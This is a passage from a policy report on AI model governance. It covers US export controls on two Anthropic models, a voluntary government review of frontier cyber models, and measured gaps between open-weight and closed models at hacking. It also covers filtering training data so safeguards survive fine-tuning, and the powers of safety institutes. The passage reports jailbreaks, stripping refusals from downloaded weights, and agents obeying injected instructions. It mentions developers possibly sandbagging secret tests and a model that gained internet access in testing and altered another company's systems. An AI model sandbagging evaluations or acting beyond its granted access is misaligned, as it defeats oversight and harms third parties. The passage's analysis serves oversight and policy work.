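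Past practice favours customers who use a model remotely. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology does not count as a release unless the technology is revealed. Both points suggest that a model's answers are a service, like the results of a calculation on a rented computer.

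The government's best reply is that people can obtain the technology through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. If distillation transfers a model's abilities, a ban that covers only the weights leaves a large gap.

The Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every model answer a controlled release.

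Distillation also involves far more queries than an ordinary customer would send. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to the three companies it accused of it in February. A customer who asked 100 questions a day would take more than 400 years to ask that many. Distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use or exclude particular companies, but a poor reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from using the model at all.

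Rozenshtein suggests instead that the controlled technology is the answer itself. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, wherever they came from. This argument is more promising because the user does receive the answer. But it covers only dangerous answers, so a blanket ban makes sense only if the filters cannot be trusted to stop them. In its letter, Commerce also named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

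Commerce's stated grounds were another difficulty. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. That risk may have been real, since foreign spies would certainly want a model that is good at hacking, but Commerce used the regulation to exclude the citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

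The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software, but this argument looks weaker because Anthropic never distributed Fable as software. It is hard to argue that answering many prompts publishes a model if answering prompts does not release it.

No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

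Congress could settle part of the question. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Critics of the June order argue that the House would not have needed to pass the bill if BIS already had this power. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency already has.

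The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown described it on 30 June. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If it passes, BIS would still have to establish that a particular model is a controlled item. According to *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), Commerce issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing power. That rule targets companies that rent powerful chips, which is a different problem from customers who query a finished model.

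### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June offers a more cooperative way to decide who receives a model. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary process for what it calls covered frontier models, which are models with advanced cyber abilities. It works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop the classified tests and the threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials.
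2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government has to accept terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as power companies repair their systems before attackers have the same abilities.
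4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and the public's.

The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Fable and Mythos. This requirement is legally consistent with the order because the disclaimer covers only section 3 and Commerce used a different law. But a developer that has seen the June letter may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review. The five senators asked the administration what legal authority it relies on when it requests changes to a model that it could instead subject to export controls.

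The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if important developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It also warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. A custodian that pooled model weights would face a more serious form of the same problem.

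Thirty days is barely enough for outside testing. It contains about 21 working days, and Charnock and colleagues suggested at least 20 for even the shallowest level of testing. The agencies may also want some of that time to find flaws in their own software with the model. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Theo Bearman argues for longer access and a role for independent testers, whom the order does not mention. He also wants the definition to cover biological, chemical and other dangers. The institute's experts otherwise broadly welcome the order.

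The terms on use deserve more attention than they have received, because the NSA may want to use the models it assesses. Three days after the order, the president issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. If an agency used a model lent for testing to hack, it would be diverting the model. The terms should forbid this, or at least require the developer's explicit consent.

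### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn this outline into a detailed framework. The White House announced on 3 August that they had finished on time, but did not publish the result. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

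Nolan (2026) gives the fullest account in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, drawing on other reports and on people familiar with the discussions. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, although one source said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. It appears to leave out open-weight models. Officials reportedly asked developers to submit models nearly ready for launch, and staff from several agencies will review them.

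Nolan also reports that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. She takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the restriction would partly address the risk that a company uses a dangerous model internally before outsiders have examined it. It is unclear from the reports who would run these environments or whether the government would receive the weights. If it did, the review would create temporary government copies, with the dangers of any second copy, and the security of the environments would matter more than anything else in the framework.

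Critics object that the public cannot judge secret rules. Hickok complains that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She contrasts this with drug approval and car safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and courts can review the records. Only a few companies attended the briefing, and smaller developers also worry that customers may come to prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

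The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. An adversary who read them would learn which kinds of attack the government can detect, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold. A commentary in Semafor argues that there is not much to hide yet, because the science of AI safety is as immature as aviation safety was in the 1920s. On this view, the framework's real value is to give the government advance notice of new cyber abilities, and the government would want to keep what it learned private anyway.

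That is a fair description of the science, but it does not justify hiding the procedure. The government could keep its test questions secret while publishing who makes each decision, how long a review lasts, what protections apply to the model and how a developer can challenge the result. Publishing these details would not help a hacker. The senators asked for much of this in August, including an appeal process and a way to distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that makes the whole model too dangerous.

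### Choosing trusted partners

The government and the developer have to weigh what each partner could repair against the risk that someone will misuse its access. If there is a 1% chance each year that an outsider gets into the model through any given partner, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such breach in a year is about 10% with 10 partners, 39% with 50, and 87% with 200. The 1% figure is invented, but the Claude Mythos Preview breach in April showed that the danger is real.

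The benefits grow less steadily, because some partners can protect far more people than others. If the maintainers of a widely used operating system find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. A rural hospital that finds the same flaw can usually only report it and wait for a fix. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might receive help, including covered models where appropriate. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that such organisations have small budgets and few security staff, so access alone will not make them much safer. It would often be better to give the model to their software suppliers and help the hospitals install the repairs.

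The early group should therefore be small and consist mainly of organisations that can fix software that many others depend on. It should include some foreign organisations, because American hospitals and banks also run software from abroad. The exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos only for a set of American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

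There is a reasonable case for keeping the partners' names private, since hackers could use a list to choose targets. The case for keeping the selection criteria private is weaker. Early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage, and without public criteria a rejected company cannot tell whether officials doubted its security or preferred its competitor.

### What remains for CAISI

The order does not name CAISI. It gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, a consulting role and lets the NSA decide which models are covered. The senators asked the administration to explain what role CAISI would have.

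CAISI's own voluntary agreements with developers are still in place. Because the order deals only with cyber abilities, these agreements remain an important way to test whether new models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The order's benchmarks measure what a model can do, whereas the June dispute was about whether Fable's filters worked. CAISI already tests both abilities and filters. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for the tests, but it did not name CAISI as the recipient.

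CAISI could also help decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion because other models could do the same things. But a company should not be the only judge of flaws in its own product, and a rival or an investor may have interests of its own. CAISI is well suited to maintain the scale and check the scores because it is part of NIST, whose main business is measurement.

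CAISI could best help officials decide who gets access to a model by comparing it with what is already available. Before officials restrict a model, they need to know what it would let an attacker do that the best alternative, including models anyone can download, would not. CAISI tests American models before release and has assessed several leading Chinese ones, so it could keep this comparison up to date. It could then give officials a first answer within a day of a report like Amazon's, and publish a short summary once the developer had fixed the flaw.

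## Models whose weights are released to everyone

Restricting a closed model achieves little if attackers can download another model that does the same things. A custodian can control a model only while it can supervise everyone who has a copy, and once a developer publishes the weights, nobody knows who has one. Storing published weights in a government vault would therefore be harmless but would not protect anything.

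An institute can still test the model before publication, measure how far open models trail closed ones, study safeguards that are hard to remove, and warn defenders what to expect. Open models are also easier to study. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, so they could have examined or altered any part of the model.

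### How AISI measured the gap

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. The testers matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models that performed about equally well, then counted the months between the release dates.

The tests began with 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight would normally need a security expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before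 it.

The testers also tried the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model of its time. The headline lag of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and DeepSeek's model was further behind on this test.

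AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. A model may also have stalled because it lost track of a long task, not because it lacked hacking skill. The testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The earlier estimate of a six to ten month gap comes from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, so it is hard for outsiders to check that the gap has narrowed.

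In July, AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would match the large jump that closed models had made that spring. An open model had done so by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot AI's Kimi with Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defences. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few runs, that is effectively a tie. Every machine on that network had real-time antivirus software, and a successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

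Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, just under five months later. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". But neither model could complete Zero Energy, the network that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into every time.

### Why other estimates differ

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 nearly equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, and both models scored 96% or more on two of them. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. Well-known test questions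 can also end up in a model's training data.

To combine many tests into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

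A single score can hide a model's strengths. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking, which matters more to anyone worried about attacks.

Researchers outside government have reached a similar range. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber abilities alone. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the smallest recent figure, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind in general ability on the day its weights came out.

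| Source | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Just under 5 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
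| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

An open model's gap is smallest on the day of its release. By 3 December, Kimi's gap had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed without a better open model. If one comes out every three months, the average gap is about six weeks longer than the gap on release day. The gap also varies by country. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out.

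Much less is known about GLM-5.2's abilities in biology. CAISI tested how readily the model answered sensitive biological questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the model a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks.

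### What a few months are worth

Guarding a closed model's weights keeps its abilities away from attackers until an open model catches up. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and starts selling access in March, and an open model matches it in August. Stealing the weights would give an attacker a seven-month head start in January but only one month in July. The weights therefore need the most protection before release and shortly afterwards. The developer could relax that protection once open models match every dangerous ability the closed one has.

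If defenders use the delay to fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months (an invented rate), 6% are still vulnerable after eight months, the middle of AISI's old range, and 15% after five and a half months, the middle of the new one. The narrower gap would leave more than twice as many systems exposed when an open model catches up. The delay helps little if defenders don't use it, and it probably also helps less against biological weapons, because five months is enough time for a company to repair a program but not for a country to stockpile a new vaccine.

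Theft still matters even though the gap between closed and open models is short. A thief who published a stolen frontier model would close the gap immediately, and a rival developer could use it to catch up faster. Each new closed model restores the lead, so a developer that never loses its weights could keep attackers who rely on open models about five months behind indefinitely.

An institute can also use the gap to forecast. Moonshot's October launch post compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with GPT-6 Astra, so Astra was in use by then. If the gap stays between four and seven months, an open model should be able to break into a network like Zero Energy by about the end of May 2027. The forecast could easily be wrong, but a date and a list of the defences that failed would help a hospital's security team more than a general warning that AI is improving.

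### Testing before publication

Moonshot has made it easier to test its models before their weights are public by selling access to the models first. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

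Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. It did not refuse any of the work.

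The testing was quick and useful, but if the results had been alarming, the institutes could only have warned people. Eleven days is also a short time to study a model or repair anything. Moonshot again left 11 days between the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the date by which it promised to release the weights. AISI published its results more than a month after the weights came out.

Before publication, testers should also test what the model could do after retraining. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such a worst-case test crucial for open releases. CAISI did not run one on GLM-5.2 and left the model's built-in safeguards active throughout its evaluation. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower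 bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The same caution applies to CAISI's results from September 2025. The most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. But serious attackers have little need of a jailbreak, because they can cheaply strip out a downloaded model's refusals. CAISI also found that agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. This finding is more useful, because it shows honest businesses that the model could be turned against them.

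OpenAI carried out a worst-case test on gpt-oss. The researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it to be as capable in biology as they could, and found that other open models were already nearly as capable. That helped persuade OpenAI to release the model. The reasoning is sound for one release but risky as a general rule. If ten developers in turn each release a model 5% more dangerous than the last, the final one is 63% more dangerous than the model they started from. An institute could prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed level of danger as well as with its predecessor.

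Most developers in China do not publish the results of safety tests, if they run them at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, and just nine of those 31 had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

### Safeguards that resist removal

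Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Researchers have tried to train refusals that survive tampering, but AISI reports that a few minutes of further training on a few dozen examples can undo the protection current methods provide. A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

AISI tested this in the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, written with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. A program flagged documents containing suspicious biological terms, and a small language model decided which of those to remove. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered text, and then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed.

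The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training, and the models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering therefore gives developers a safeguard that does not disappear as soon as someone downloads the weights.

This makes misuse harder but does not prevent it. Training a model this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or roughly nine hours on the AI chip described earlier. A determined group could do far more training than that, but it would have more trouble finding the right text and knowing whether the model had learned it correctly.

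The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with the right papers, or a search tool that finds them, could supply much of the missing knowledge. A frontier model is also far larger than the ones in the experiment, and might be able to infer some of what was filtered out from ordinary biology. Filtering would be harder still for hacking, because a model that can repair software already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Filtering also does nothing about models that are already public.

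Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it after the main training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is more care than most developers have shown. But the reduced version still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and someone with the weights could try to train the ability back in.

### Whether to restrict open release

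In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare the added risk of open models with that of closed models and existing technology, and be ready to act if the danger grew. This was reasonable in 2024, when no open model could attack a company network by itself. An open model can now do this, at least on a small network with no one defending it, so the government should, at a minimum, repeat the assessment.

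The case for openness is also stronger than it was in 2024. Open models let small companies compete without paying a rival for access, and researchers can examine them in ways that few closed developers allow. AISI's own team that studies how models work relies on them. Users can also keep running an open model they have downloaded, even if its supplier withdraws it. Foreign users of two closed Anthropic models had no remedy when the American government cut them off in June 2026.

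Open models can help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can stop millions of other attacks. The Next Web reported that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each is probably right about some defenders. A software company with good engineers may gain more from an open model than it loses, while a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff probably won't.

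One compromise is to make a model's openness depend on its risk. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that safety institutes help set the thresholds and tests. Under their proposal, most models could remain open. More dangerous models with clear scientific value would go only to approved researchers, who would either download them or use them in a protected environment without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never be safe enough for most people to use.

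Of these options, the protected environment is much better for dangerous models, because weights sent to approved researchers can leak, as LLaMA's did. The larger problem is that tiers work only if all the leading developers adopt them. If Anthropic withholds a model and a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous one five months later, the tiers have delayed public access to such a model by five months.

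MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants Congress to make reviews compulsory and ban models that fail them, whether open or closed. He opposes a general ban on open models. To the objection that criminals would download a banned model from abroad, he replies that the government could stop Hugging Face from hosting it and American cloud companies from running it.

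A ban would work better for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, so most criminals would have to rent the hardware, and a ban could make the model considerably harder for them to use. But it would not stop a foreign government, a gang with a foreign cloud account, or anyone content with a smaller model. It would also take the model away from law-abiding Americans who use it for defence, so a government should reserve such bans for models clearly more dangerous than what is already available.

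### The dispute over the American review

The White House has not published its review framework, and the evidence that it leaves out open models is second-hand. The Next Web wrote that the framework "reportedly" does not cover them so far, and MacCarthy calls the exclusion apparent. He attributes it partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, who were responding to hints from officials that the government might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation.

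MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a security test, a mistake by the testing company gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion is real, that version could go unreviewed because Meta had chosen to release its weights, even though such a release can't be reversed.

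The practical case for excluding open models is stronger than the industry's general praise of openness. If the review exists to give the government early notice of new abilities, closed models can provide it, because they reach each level months before open ones. Most of the leading open models also come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to submit them to an American agency. A review that covered only American open models would miss the most capable ones and might push users towards them.

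Even with early notice of an ability, an institute may not know which published model has it, how well that model's safeguards resist removal, or when anyone will be able to download it. CAISI could learn much of this without China's cooperation, as it did for Kimi K3, by testing models as soon as their developers start selling access. The simplest rule for American developers would be to base the review on what a model can do and finish it before the weights are released. European policy is closer to this rule. The EU's code of practice covers both open and closed models and puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, because nobody can monitor a model after people have downloaded it.

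## Whether an institute can be trusted and obeyed

A review before release works only if developers have to submit their models. Custody would demand more, because developers would be handing over their most valuable property. A custodian therefore needs the power to obtain the weights. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill cannot misuse weights it is never given, but it cannot protect them either. A custodian also needs limits on what it and its government may do with the weights, because an institute that could seize any model might be the most dangerous holder of all.

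### What the three institutes can demand

Only the EU AI Office has a law behind it that obliges developers to cooperate.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government policy and voluntary agreements | Government policy and voluntary agreements | The AI Act |
| Power to demand access | None | None | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
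| Money | About $80 million a year, going by ABC News' comparison with CAISI | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | No permanent head in November 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Secrecy | Official Secrets Act and duties of confidence | Trade Secrets Act | The AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Political control | Cabinet Office ministers | The commerce secretary | The European Commission |

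The European Commission has strong formal powers. It can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through the provider's service or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million for refusing. But the Act does not expressly mention taking a copy of the weights, and a provider could reasonably argue that the Commission can learn what it needs without one. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it has had little chance to show how strictly it will enforce its powers.

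The secrecy rules are decent in all three places. A British official can go to prison for some damaging leaks, and an American one for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The AI Act also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But rules against leaks mainly guard against disloyal employees, and they offer much less protection if a minister orders the institute to share a model with another part of the government.

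### The Mythos 5.1 episode

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received access, and that this was the first major model released without the British institute getting access beforehand, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

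Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, which the company released to the public that day with stricter safeguards. AISI could therefore still test Fable as an ordinary customer. But it had lost the chance to test the model in the weeks before launch, when a developer can most easily fix what testers find, and to use a version whose filters would not interfere with its hacking tests.

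The British government did not criticise Anthropic. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who said that AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. This was good evidence that American developers as a group had not abandoned the institute. But OpenAI had also shared its model by choice, so the reply did not address the institute's reliance on voluntary access.

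The European Union did slightly better. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months to get access to the older Mythos 5 and began testing it that same week, but had no access to Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether the AI Office, which is separate from ENISA, could have legally demanded the newer model. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, which suggests that it was not on the EU market. But if the company was selling Fable 5.1 in Europe, the underlying model was on the market under another name, and the Commission would have had a fair claim to evaluate it, though even a successful claim would have come after the release.

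#### Washington's request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

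That is a reasonable aim, since a government that expects a new model to break into its networks will want to repair them first. But AISI is a small group of testers working for a close ally, and giving it early access adds much less risk than a commercial launch. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra unless American officials had already finished with that model.

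The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The same request may explain Mythos 5.1, since the timing fits and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access, but neither Anthropic nor the government has confirmed this. Another possible reason is that AISI was still rebuilding its test facility after the July incident, but this explanation is weaker because the incident had also involved OpenAI's models and OpenAI kept sharing.

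On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

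AISI seems to have tested a later Anthropic model. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, has a section on the institute's tests. Developers usually publish a system card on the day of release, so the tests probably took place before the release. The section is among the alignment results, which suggests that AISI examined how the model behaves, either as well as or instead of how well it can hack.

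#### What goodwill is worth

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the September report "just the start". He wrote that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts against his forecast. But AISI regained its access because a minister lobbied a foreign government, which might not listen next time, and that dependence supports his reasoning.

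Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Britain could require tests before a model goes on sale there, but it accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so a developer might prefer to launch there late or not at all. The United States could also order the developer not to comply. Compulsory testing would be much more effective in the United States, where the leading developers are, or across the European Union, a much bigger market than Britain.

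Private testers depend on goodwill too. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement before the model's release. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary of its findings before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this at the top of its report, and nothing suggests that Anthropic distorted the findings. Still, an institute with a legal right of access would not need to let a company edit its conclusions.

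The episode involved only access to a model through a service. A government that asks its companies to deny an ally even that access is very unlikely to let them send the ally their weights.

### When the state misuses the model

A thief might divert a model from a public custodian, but so might the custodian's own government, which could use a model held for testing or safekeeping to spy, attack or compete.

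Surveillance is the clearest danger, because with a language model, a state is no longer limited by how many people it has to read what it collects. Suppose a government intercepts 50 short messages a day from each of 10 million people. An analyst who read one message every five seconds for eight hours would read 5,760, so reading all 500 million would take about 87,000 analysts. At 20 tokens a message, they come to 10 billion tokens, which a model could read for $10,000 a day at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

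If a government tried to buy this as a service, the provider could see what was happening and refuse. A government that held the weights could do it without the provider's knowledge. Holding the weights therefore adds a risk that testing through the developer's service largely avoids.

Hacking poses a similar problem. If a custodian used a deposited model to find flaws in hospital software, an intelligence agency could use the resulting list to break into hospitals abroad. The agency might then keep the flaws secret, as the NSA did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

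Foreign developers would worry most that an institute might give their competitors an advantage. Its staff might learn how a model works, and their government might want to help a domestic company catch up. Even without the weights, a few details of the architecture or the training data could save a rival months of work.

Governments have used public custodians against the people those custodians promised to protect. The US Census Bureau had promised to keep people's answers confidential, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942 as a wartime measure. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The disclosure was legal and required no break-in, because the emergency had changed the rules for information the government already held. The same could happen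 to model weights held by an institute.

### Which limits would hold

#### Separation from intelligence agencies

Separating an institute completely from intelligence agencies would keep them away from the model weights it stores, but it would probably make the institute less secure, because it needs their expertise. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI strengthen its test facility, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

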